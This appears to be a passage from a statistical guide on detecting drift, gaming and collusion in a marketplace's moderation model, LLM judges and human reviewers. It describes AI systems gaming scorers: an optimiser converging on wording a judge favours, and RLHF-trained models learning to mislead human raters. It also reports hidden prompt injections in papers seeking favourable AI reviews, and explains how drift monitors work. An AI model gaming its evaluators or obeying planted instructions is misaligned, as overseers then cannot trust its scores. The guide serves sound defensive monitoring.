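Before collecting new labels, the analyst should split the existing disagreements by reviewer. Suppose four reviewers each label 100 listings, and one who has become stricter accounts for all 12 extra disagreements. That reviewer now disagrees with the model on 16% of listings, while the others still disagree on 4%. Half of the possible pairs of reviewers include the stricter one, so agreement between reviewers would fall from 95% to about 89%.

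### When the model is weak on new cases

Kleinkop and colleagues give an example of a model doing worse without changing. They ran language-model judges on streams of 500 turns from shopping conversations and periodically revised the judges' prompts to fit recent human ratings. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of ratings in the stream. In one setup, the judge's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.37 just before the shift to 0.66 just after it, with no prompt change in between. An anchor set of earlier conversations would not have shown this rise in error.

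Judging by the reported figures, the original, unrevised prompt's error fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 over the same period, so the new conversations weren't simply harder. The revisions had probably fitted the judge too closely to the earlier conversations, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't establish this. Further revisions brought the error down to 0.52 by the end of the stream, which was still worse than before the shift. A team that retunes its model to fix a weakness on new cases should also check the new version on older cases, since the earlier mix of cases may return.

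### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

Li built a monitor that automatically attributes falling scores either to a decline in the product, such as a chatbot, or to a change in the language-model judge that scores it. The main monitor tracks each combination of topic and criterion. An inexpensive judge scores every answer, and a more expensive one scores 30% of them.

A second monitor watches the anchors. After every fifth answer, the expensive judge re-scores one item drawn at random from 200 with frozen human ratings. All scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives an anchor y and people gave it h, Li calculates

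g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 when the two scores match. Let q be the average of g over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts. Each re-scored anchor then updates two e-processes, multiplying one by 1 + λ(q − g) and the other by 1 + λ(g − q), where λ is the size of the bet. The first grows if the judge has become harsher, and the second if it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, g still averages q, so both bets are fair.

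Li runs this pair for each of R criteria and raises an alarm when any value reaches 2R/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and an α of 10%, the alarm level is 100.

The items and their human ratings are frozen, so only a changed judge can move g. Li proves that if only the product changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most α. But the judge may still have changed when there is no anchor alarm, because the monitor may not have re-scored enough anchors to detect it.

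A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the main alarm may come before the anchor alarm. Li's guard-window rule therefore waits before attributing the drift to a cause. It attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within W answers after it, and to the product if W answers follow the main alarm with no anchor alarm.

If both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is that the judge changed, even if the product has also got worse. This is reasonable, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence against the product. But the team then can't identify a real fault in the product until it has a judge it can trust.

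### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated stream had 1,200 cases, with a change after the first 300. Li ran each condition 60 times with different random seeds.

One test replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on average. The largest increase on any criterion was 0.07. The monitor detected this change in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the product. The 60 detections on the chatbot answers probably include two false alarms from before the change, because another of Li's tables gives a detection rate of 97%. Detection was slow, with a median of about 500 cases on the chatbot answers and 555 on the summaries.

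Unsurprisingly, the monitor never identified the product as the cause here, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge raised them. Li acknowledges this and treats a second change, to a stricter prompt, as the real test. The new prompt told the judge to choose the lower score when undecided between two. It lowered average scores by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries, and by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five criteria for the chatbot answers.

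The table shows how often the monitor wrongly blamed the product for the stricter prompt:

| Guard window (W) | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 29 of 120 runs | 5 of 120 runs |
| 150 cases | 18 of 120 runs | 1 of 120 runs |
| 300 cases | 10 of 120 runs | 0 of 120 runs |

With the widest window, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and 120 of 120 on the summaries. The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for the summaries, but its results table lists only two conditions of 60 runs each. In one of those conditions the product had also got worse, and Li counts blaming the judge as correct there too.

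The summaries probably did better because the stricter prompt changed their scores more. The anchor alarm came after a median of 205 cases for the summaries and 370 for the chatbot answers.

### Too few anchors

Li also tried a smaller version with 50 anchors, re-scoring one after every 20 cases. This time the change in the judge was artificial and lowered its scores by 0.25 on average, and the guard window was 50 cases. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every 5 cases, the monitor never wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product on the chatbot answers, and did so in 5 of 60 runs on the summaries. With the smaller version, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries.

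The cheaper version still detected a change in every run, but it usually gave the wrong cause because the main monitor raised its alarm roughly 300 cases before the anchors did. Making the main monitor more sensitive causes more of these mistakes unless the team also re-scores anchors more often.

A team could avoid most of this problem by re-scoring the whole anchor set as soon as the main alarm goes off. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call to the expensive judge, re-scoring 200 anchors would cost about 31 cents.

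Comparing the judge's new scores with its own earlier scores would also remove much of the noise. When Li changed the judge's version, 63.6% of the helpfulness scores on the chatbot answers stayed the same, and the average rose by 0.064. If nearly all the scores that changed moved by one step on the scale (0.25), a rise of that size across 200 anchors would be more than six times its standard error. Human ratings would then be needed only to judge whether the new version was better or worse.

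Regular re-scoring is still necessary because a judge that has become more lenient can hide a real decline in the product. The main alarm would then not go off to prompt a check.

### The detectors compared

Li also ran two older detectors on the same sequence of re-scored anchors. After every new score, the rolling test compares the most recent anchors with the baseline at the 5% level. Li describes this as standard industry practice. The Page–Hinkley test is related to the CUSUM, and Li set its alarm level using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed.

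| | E-process | Rolling test | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, chatbot answers | 3% | 75% | 8% |
| False alarms, summaries | 3% | 67% | 3% |
| New version detected, chatbot answers | 97% | 73% | 8% |
| New version detected, summaries | 83% | 83% | 40% |
| Stricter prompt detected, chatbot answers | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| Stricter prompt detected, summaries | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The rolling test's detection rates mean little, because it raises an alarm on most streams whether or not anything has changed. On the chatbot answers, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

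The Page–Hinkley results are more informative. The test raised few false alarms but missed most of the version changes, which were small. That isn't strong evidence against CUSUMs in general, because one tuned to smaller shifts might have done better.

### Severity and new model versions

Some version changes affect scores much more than the one Li tested. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit from August 2026, examined 12 language models that scored student essays. Pre-registered means that its hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 essays in English, each at least three times.

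The Brazilian essays have scores from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient model, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation, so the correlations couldn't show this gap.

Trained markers differ much less in severity than models do. On the English essays, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers', measured by standard deviation. The gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between two trained markers, but this exaggerates the difference because the extremes of 11 models will usually be further apart than two people.

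The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older and newer version | Change in average score | Correlation with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

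All five changes were larger than chance would explain, but the correlation with human scores never fell. A team that monitored only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement when Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points.

Quadratic weighted kappa was more useful. It changed in four of the five comparisons, although the audit had predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change while kappa stayed the same. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose from 0.18 to 0.33 between the two Nova models. These were openly named versions, so the results show how much an update can change scores but not how often vendors make unannounced updates.

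The audit then tested a simple monitor that scores the same 20 essays with both versions and runs a paired t-test on the differences. In repeated draws from the data, the monitor detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays. With 20 essays, a monitor based on kappa detected the 133-point change 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

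For an 80% chance of detecting a change of Δ points at the 5% level, a team needs roughly

n = 7.8 × (σ / Δ)²

essays, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores on an essay. In the audit σ ranged from 47 to 104. If it is 100, a 50-point change takes about 31 essays and a 25-point change about 125.

This monitor needs scores from the older version, which may not be available later. During the audit, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like the author's. A team should therefore save anchor scores while each version is still running.

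It should also re-score anchors on a schedule instead of waiting for an announced release. Zhang and Esposito found that the quality of their interviewing agent changed noticeably between logged releases. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, their uncertainty about the agent's quality was as large as the biggest change they had seen at any release, though they describe this estimate as imprecise.

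Severity matters most when a score leads directly to a decision. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Estimating the model's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it cut this to 10%. However, 16% of essays now passed on the corrected scores but failed on the human ones. The correction fixed Nova Lite's average severity but not its disagreements with people about individual essays.

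### Reviewers with different standards

Zhang and Esposito, who found that a stricter new reviewer had hidden an AI interviewer's improvement, write each score as

score = quality of the agent at the time + severity of the reviewer + noise.

The average score in a batch therefore includes each reviewer's severity, weighted by the share of the batch they scored. In August 2026, the new reviewer scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. The gap of 0.79 standard deviations between the two reviewers lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 even though the agent had improved by 0.48 since early May.

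Zhang and Esposito could tell drift in the reviewers from drift in the agent because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. They add that a new version of a model judge should count as a new reviewer.

The method assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, but the gap in severity between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over nine batches, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito also estimated the trend from the original reviewer's scores alone and got a similar answer (a rise of 0.124 a month instead of 0.102). But if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the agent would have seemed to improve. Zhang and Esposito could have tested for this by having them re-score some March recordings in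 August.

The two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on whether the agent responded too slowly, but barely differed on whether the video froze. Judging whether a pause is too long depends more on personal standards than noting that something happened, so the marketplace should expect more drift on whether a description is misleading than on whether a photograph shows a knife.

Large marking programmes often estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model. For a decision to keep or remove a listing, its simplest form is

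ln(P(remove) / P(keep)) = b + s,

where b depends on how clearly the listing breaks the rule and s is the reviewer's severity. Suppose one reviewer's severity is 0.5 higher than average. A borderline listing that an average reviewer would remove 50% of the time now has a 62% chance of removal, but for a listing with a 2% chance it rises only to about 3%. Differences in severity will therefore show up mainly on borderline cases.

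Basic versions of this model keep s constant, as Zhang and Esposito's method does. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change during an assessment, and that their score for one person may depend on whom they rated before. A reviewer who has just seen ten obvious fakes may judge the next listing differently.

### How much human markers drift

Researchers have studied rater drift in essay marking for decades. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes one way to control it, in which raters score calibration sets that test whether they can apply the criteria accurately.

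Drift often affects only some markers. Myford's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* analysed marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some markers became significantly more or less accurate as marking went on, while others changed how they used the score scale. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examined whether having markers rate the same benchmark essays would make such changes easier to detect.

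The largest body of evidence comes from English tests taken by about 1.7 million American students in 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how the scoring company mixed expert-scored answers into the raters' ordinary work, where they made up 5% of the answers. Two people independently scored another 15% of answers. The company could therefore check whether raters agreed with each other and whether they still matched the experts.

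The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to expert-scored answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, they differed from the experts by an average of 0.15 points. The group's accuracy did not change over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Accuracy also varied considerably between answers, which is a reason to give different reviewers the same anchors. Performance on the qualifying tests predicted later accuracy, while experience and education did not.

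This result doesn't rule out that the raters became stricter or more lenient together, because the study measured the size of each error but not its direction. Raters who went from slightly too generous to slightly too strict could appear equally accurate throughout. For the marketplace, the analyst should track wrongful removals and missed violations separately.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that, across several rounds of testing, raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. This is reassuring about average scores, but the company does this kind of scoring itself, and opposite drifts on different traits can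 partly cancel out in a total score.

### Re-scoring old cases with new reviewers

A team can compare reviewers a year apart by having current reviewers re-score old cases. Donoghue and Sgammato call this trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. They describe choosing responses either in equal numbers from each score category or in proportion to the original score distribution.

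Sampling equal numbers of removed and kept listings gives the analyst more violations to study, but it can create the appearance of drift if only one reviewer labeled each listing originally. Suppose violations make up 10% of listings, and reviewers catch 90% of them and wrongly remove 2% of acceptable listings, both last year and now. The analyst picks 50 listings that reviewers removed last year and 50 that they kept. About one in six of the removed listings was a mistake, and current reviewers will probably keep most of those. If their errors are independent of last year's, they will remove about 39 of the 100 listings instead of 50 and seem more lenient, although their standards haven't changed.

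The team can avoid this by choosing cases based on an expert's labels and comparing the reviewers' removal rate on those cases at both times. It could also have other reviewers re-score the sample soon after the first labels, and use that result as the baseline.

### When frozen labels go out of date

Anchors can mislead because the right answers can change. Suppose 12 of the marketplace's 300 anchors show a type of knife that was once allowed, and the model kept all 12. The marketplace then bans the knife, and engineers update the model's instructions. The model now removes all 12, so it matches 240 of the frozen labels instead of 252. Its score drops from 84% to 80% because it correctly follows the new rule.

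Old labels can also hide a failure. If the engineers forget to update the model, it will still keep the knives and its anchor score will stay at 84%.

When the rule change is explicit, experts need to relabel only the 12 affected anchors, and the other 288 still provide an unbroken series. The rule change doesn't affect a comparison between the model's current and earlier answers, because that comparison uses no human labels. If only the 12 answers about knives changed, the update probably did what the engineers intended.

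Gradual changes are harder to handle because nobody announces them. Sellers may retouch photographs so often that reviewers stop treating it as misleading. The reviewers will then disagree with the old labels, but the comparison can't show whether they have become careless or the marketplace's standard has reasonably moved. Whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide which. Li acknowledges the same limit for model judges. If the standard has moved, a gap between a judge and its anchors is weaker evidence that the judge has changed, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

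If the marketplace has its regular reviewers relabel the anchor set every quarter, the labels will drift along with the reviewers, and the comparison won't show the drift. It would be better for experts who don't work in the queue to relabel the set and explain every label they change. If they change 15 of the 300 labels in a year with no new rule, either the written rule is unclear or the experts have drifted as well.

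## Recognising submissions written to fool the model

When sellers find a way to get banned goods past the marketplace's model, only one of the four readings falls: agreement between reviewers and the model on new listings. The same happens when honest sellers list a new product, so the analyst has to look at the individual disagreements to tell a campaign to fool the model from an ordinary weakness in it.

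In most of the extra disagreements during a campaign, the model's decision helps the submitter. The model keeps listings that people would remove, or gives essays higher marks than people would. The disagreements also tend to cluster, for example in a group of accounts, a few hours of one night, a template or a type of product.

Ordinary drift can produce any one of these signs. A stricter reviewer or a more lenient model version can push disagreements in one direction, and the Christmas rush can cluster them in time. A large shop with unusual stock can account for many of them, and honest sellers who copy a manufacturer's description share a template. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) describes one-sided disagreement without a campaign. E-rater, an essay-scoring engine from the testing company ETS, tended to score essays written by language models higher than human raters did. Its developers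 had calibrated it on essays by people, and the language models' prose was almost faultless but had little substance.

Several signs together are harder to explain innocently than one alone. If twenty new accounts post the same odd phrase on the same night, and human reviewers remove the posts that the model keeps, the marketplace should investigate, though the reviewers' labels can't prove intent.

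### Testing the direction

In a normal week, the person and the model disagree on 16 of the 400 sampled listings, 8 in each direction. Suppose that one week the person removes 24 listings that the model keeps, while the model still removes 8 that the person keeps. Quinn McNemar, a psychologist, published a test for this kind of imbalance in 1947. With b and c as the two counts, it gives

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8.0.

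If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur in about 0.5% of weeks (p ≈ 0.005). The test ignores the listings on which the two sides agree, so 24 against 8 would give the same p-value in a sample of 4,000.

The p-value comes from an approximation that is unreliable for small counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several alternatives and found a "mid-p" version performs well. The exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed split and of every more uneven one, which makes its p-values too large. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. If all five disagreements go the same way, the exact test gives 0.063 and the mid-p version 0.031. For 24 against 8, the mid-p version also gives about 0.005.

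A significant result may only mean that there are more violations. The table compares a campaign with a week in which violations triple but the model works as well as ever:

| | Normal week | Campaign | More violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 32 | 36 | 96 |
| Only the person removes | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the model removes | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Both keep | 352 | 332 | 274 |
| McNemar's test | 0 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
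| Model's miss rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |

McNemar's test gives a stronger result for the harmless week than for the campaign. The miss rate, the share of items removed by the human reviewer that the model keeps, distinguishes the two. It is 40% (24 of 60) in the campaign, double the normal rate. The model would miss about 64 of 320 violations over eight normal weeks, and the rise from that baseline has a p-value below 0.001. A stricter reviewer could also raise the measured miss rate, so the analyst should check the reviewers' answers on the anchors before suspecting sellers.

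McNemar's test can also miss a campaign if the normal split is uneven. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 2%, a typical week has about 2 listings that only the person removes and 9 that only the model removes. If a campaign adds 7 misses, the counts become 9 and 9, and the test statistic is 0. The analyst should instead calculate the probability that only the person removes the listing in 9 or more of 18 disagreements, given a normal share of 2 in 11. That probability is about 0.2%.

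### Finding a small campaign

The campaign in the table is large. Its 20 extra violations in the sample represent about 1,000 listings. A smaller campaign might consist of 200 prohibited listings, all of which the model keeps. About 4 of them would land in the sample, and the two counts would be 12 and 8. McNemar's test then gives 0.8 (p ≈ 0.37). Agreement falls to 95%, but it is that low or lower in about 18% of normal weeks.

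Now suppose software sorts the 400 sampled listings into 40 groups of 10 with similar wording, and the four campaign listings fall into the same group. In a normal week, 2% of sampled listings are removed by the person but kept by the model, so a group of 10 contains 0.2 of them on average. The chance that a particular group contains four or more such listings is about 1 in 33,000.

However, an analyst who looks through 40 groups will find some coincidences. In about half of normal weeks, at least one group will contain two such listings. To apply the Bonferroni correction here, the analyst multiplies each p-value by the number of groups searched:

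| Misses in a group of 10 | Chance in one group | Corrected for 40 groups | Corrected for 160 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1.6% | 65% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 0.09% | 3.5% | 14% |
| 4 or more | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last column applies if the analyst also groups the listings by account, hour and product. Three misses are then no longer convincing, but four still are. The analyst has to correct for every grouping they tried, including those that showed nothing.

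Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the groups overlap, as they do when one account posts similar listings within an hour. The analyst can instead shuffle the 12 misses at random among the 400 listings a thousand times, repeating the whole search after each shuffle. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a cluster at least as extreme as the real one.

Both methods assume that ordinary misses are independent, which is optimistic. A model that doesn't recognise a banned gadget will miss it every time, whoever sells it. Running the same search on past samples shows how often such clusters of misses appear without a campaign.

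New labels are the best way to confirm a cluster. A group of 10 in the sample represents about 500 of the week's listings, so the marketplace can draw 50 more and mix them into the ordinary review queue. Reviewers should find about one miss if nothing is wrong, and about 20 if the model misses 40% of that group. This second test needs no correction, because the analyst chose the group before seeing the new labels.

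### Essays written for scoring engines

People have tried to game essay-scoring engines for years. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) describes a 2014 demonstration by Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, in which e-rater consistently gave computer-generated nonsense a 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. A human reader would presumably have given those essays very low marks, so comparing e-rater's scores with human scores would have exposed the problem.

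Real test takers use subtler methods, such as memorising essay templates. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, studied these templates in the Pearson Test of English, which people take for purposes such as immigration and employment. Human raters found the templates hard to judge. When two raters independently labelled 4,000 essays for signs of a template, they agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.45.

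Part of the difficulty was that raters often gave a test taker the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw a template, and recognised it only after reading nearly the same language several times. Raters may therefore agree with the engine about the first essays in a campaign and disagree about later ones that are equally bad. Once the marketplace has identified a template, it should recheck earlier listings that use it, including those that both the reviewer and the model kept.

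Samant and colleagues built a detector that compares essays with known templates. On a test set of 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the others. After its release, the detection rate steadily fell. The team inspected recent essays and online forums and found that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given up templates altogether. Each update to the detector raised the rate, which then declined again.

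A fall in the number of violations a model catches is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped trying to fool it. Blind review of a random sample can help show whether they have stopped or the model is missing new versions of their tricks, provided that the reviewers can recognise those versions. Encouragingly, Samant and colleagues found that online advice increasingly told test takers to answer the question and write correct English.

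### Hidden instructions in peer review

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to language models in their papers, in case a reviewer used a chatbot to assess them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such preprints. Every instruction asked for a favourable review, and seven papers used exactly the same words.

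Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules on AI. Lin replies that a real trap would reveal the use of a chatbot without helping the author. The requests for praise are good evidence against this defence, because a trap doesn't need them. The repeated wording is weaker evidence of a plan. Lin thinks it suggests that authors copied the instructions from each other, and authors can take the same template from a common source without coordinating.

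The 18 papers are a minimum, since authors could remove the text before making a paper public. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a hidden instruction that doesn't appear in the journal version. It also reports that a biomechanics journal's publisher retracted a paper over a hidden prompt.

It is unclear how often the instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. A conference could check for an effect by comparing scores from reviewers who use language models with scores from reviewers who don't. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a similar comparison for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The organisers used randomisation in assigning reviewers to stricter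 or looser rules on language models, partly to measure whether outcomes differed.

Conferences became stricter about hidden prompts between 2025 and 2026. ICML learned of them in 2025 only after it had chosen which papers to accept. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer wasn't allowed to use a language model. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but let those acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* makes prompt injection grounds for rejecting all of an author's submissions, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

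The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) adopted a similar policy for 2026. It treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion by the author, and also holds the reviewer responsible if a chatbot follows the prompt and the reviewer submits the result. ICLR (2026) says in its retrospective that it enforced its rules on language models mainly by flagging machine-written reviews and invented references. The retrospective gives no count of hidden prompts, so it offers little evidence on whether the rule against them deterred anyone.

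Organisers have also used hidden text to catch reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML 2026 hid an instruction in each paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. This exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review by anyone who had made that agreement. This is a family-wise error rate, the same kind of guarantee an analyst wants when searching many clusters. A person also checked every flagged review.

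NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026, and one reviewer initially blamed the authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, rejected a paper after seeing the hidden text. He withdrew the objection when he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. Its presence in papers by unrelated authors suggested that the organisers had inserted it.

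Submissions can manipulate a model through their visible wording, which a search for hidden text won't detect. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) found that rewording papers without changing their science raised ratings by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale when one model reviewed them and by 0.88 when another did. The changes were hard to tell from ordinary editing. There may be no single template to search for, but a human reviewer who doesn't see the model's assessment may still give the paper a lower score than the model did.

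### Models trained against a scorer

Disagreement can favour the submitter even when nobody intends to cheat. If engineers train a model to earn high ratings from an automated scorer, training rewards any output that raises the ratings, including output that benefits from the scorer's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which further increases in the scorer's rating reduce true quality.

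*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the best-known early experiments. The researchers used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human raters and trained other scorers, called proxies, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. When the researchers simply picked the answer that the proxy rated highest from several candidates, the change in the gold score was roughly

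R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β, and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and disappears by the time d is 10. The proxy's own rating kept rising.

Because these experiments used a model in place of human raters, they can't show when human ratings would start to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work from 2024 that also found over-optimisation, with the same rise and fall, in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate scorer.

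*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) studied software that improves an AI agent by repeatedly revising it and keeping the changes that a language-model judge prefers. The revisions converged on wording that the judge favoured, because imitating that wording was easier than doing the task more precisely. The software was given no information about this weakness. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases was 100% with the exploit, against 68.1% without it.

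Wahi also tried to improve a model that judges code quality, but tuning it on 10 cases fitted it to those cases instead of to human judgement in general. After six rounds, it matched the reference labels on 52% of 54 code repositories. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that people had labelled only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on human labels had labelled the rest. The 52% therefore mostly measures agreement between two models and is weak evidence about agreement with people.

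To monitor this kind of training, a team needs fresh human ratings of the model's latest output. Suppose the marketplace trains a model to draft product descriptions and rewards it for high clarity scores from a language-model judge. After each round of training, people rate 100 new drafts from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores:

| Training round | Judge's average | People's average | Gap |
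|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

If the gap on individual drafts has a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 100 drafts has a standard error of 0.1. The increase from 0.2 to 0.6 is nearly three times its standard error, so the team has a warning after the second round, before people's ratings fall. An anchor set of old descriptions wouldn't give this warning, because it wouldn't contain the features in the new drafts that fool the model.

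Checks with known answers can also help. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a model trained against a judge without reference answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. It describes one training method that limits this by testing updates to the judge on questions whose answers software can verify.

### When people are fooled too

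Training on human ratings doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training on people's preferences. Participants had limited time, such as 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers already knew which answers were right.

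After training, the models were better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The participants' false-positive rate, which is how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. People with more time might have done better, but reviewers working through a queue rarely have much time per case.

In the marketplace's large campaign, 16 prohibited listings in the sample got past the model but not the reviewers. If they had fooled the reviewers too, they would have been shared errors, like the counterfeit handbags described earlier. McNemar's test would have given 0, because the model and the reviewers would again each have removed 8 listings that the other kept. The measured miss rate would even have fallen, from 20% to 18%, because the reviewers would have counted only 8 misses among 44 violations.

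The marketplace could still look for unusual groups of listings that both sides kept, such as many new accounts with the same text, but it would need another way to learn whether those listings broke the rule, such as buying the products and having experts examine them. In this example, the campaign makes up 16 of the 348 listings that both sides kept, or 4.6%. Buying products from 65 of the 348 listings, chosen at random, would give about a 95% chance of including at least one from the campaign.

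## Recognising reviewers who act together

Reviewers can also leave prohibited listings up on purpose. A reviewer who acts alone to clear a friend's listings will disagree with colleagues about them, so comparing reviewers' labels may expose the manipulation. It is harder to detect when several reviewers clear the same listings, because their labels agree.

Suppose ten reviewers at the marketplace label the same listings, and each independently mislabels 2.5% of them. Any two agree on about 95.1% of the listings. Four reviewers then make a pact to copy one member's labels, except that all four keep prohibited listings from a few sellers they know. Those listings make up 1% of the total.

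| Pairs of reviewers | Number of pairs | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the pact | 6 | 95.1% | 100% |
| One in the pact | 24 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Neither in the pact | 15 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| All pairs | 45 | 95.1% | 95.3% |

Average agreement rises slightly, and it would reach 96.3% if six reviewers joined the pact. An analyst has to look at each pair separately to see that four people agree too often with each other and slightly too rarely with everyone else.

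### Counting shared errors

Cases with known answers allow a stronger test. Suppose two reviewers label the same 500 listings and each is right 90% of the time, so each makes 50 errors. If their errors are independent, the number they share should be about

500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5.

If they share 30, chance isn't a plausible explanation, because it would produce that many less than once in a trillion times. The shared errors also make the two reviewers look more reliable. They agree on 82% of listings when they share 5 errors and on 92% when they share 30, although neither is more accurate.

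An expert can check a random 100 rather than all 500. The two reviewers should share about one error in that sample, and the chance of six or more is about 0.05%. However, ten reviewers make 45 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction raises that figure to 2.4%. Forty reviewers make 780 pairs, so six shared errors in one pair would be unremarkable.

Identical mistakes are stronger evidence that reviewers are acting together when there are more possible labels. If there are five labels and the wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, two reviewers who err independently will pick the same wrong label only a quarter of the time.

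### Innocent explanations

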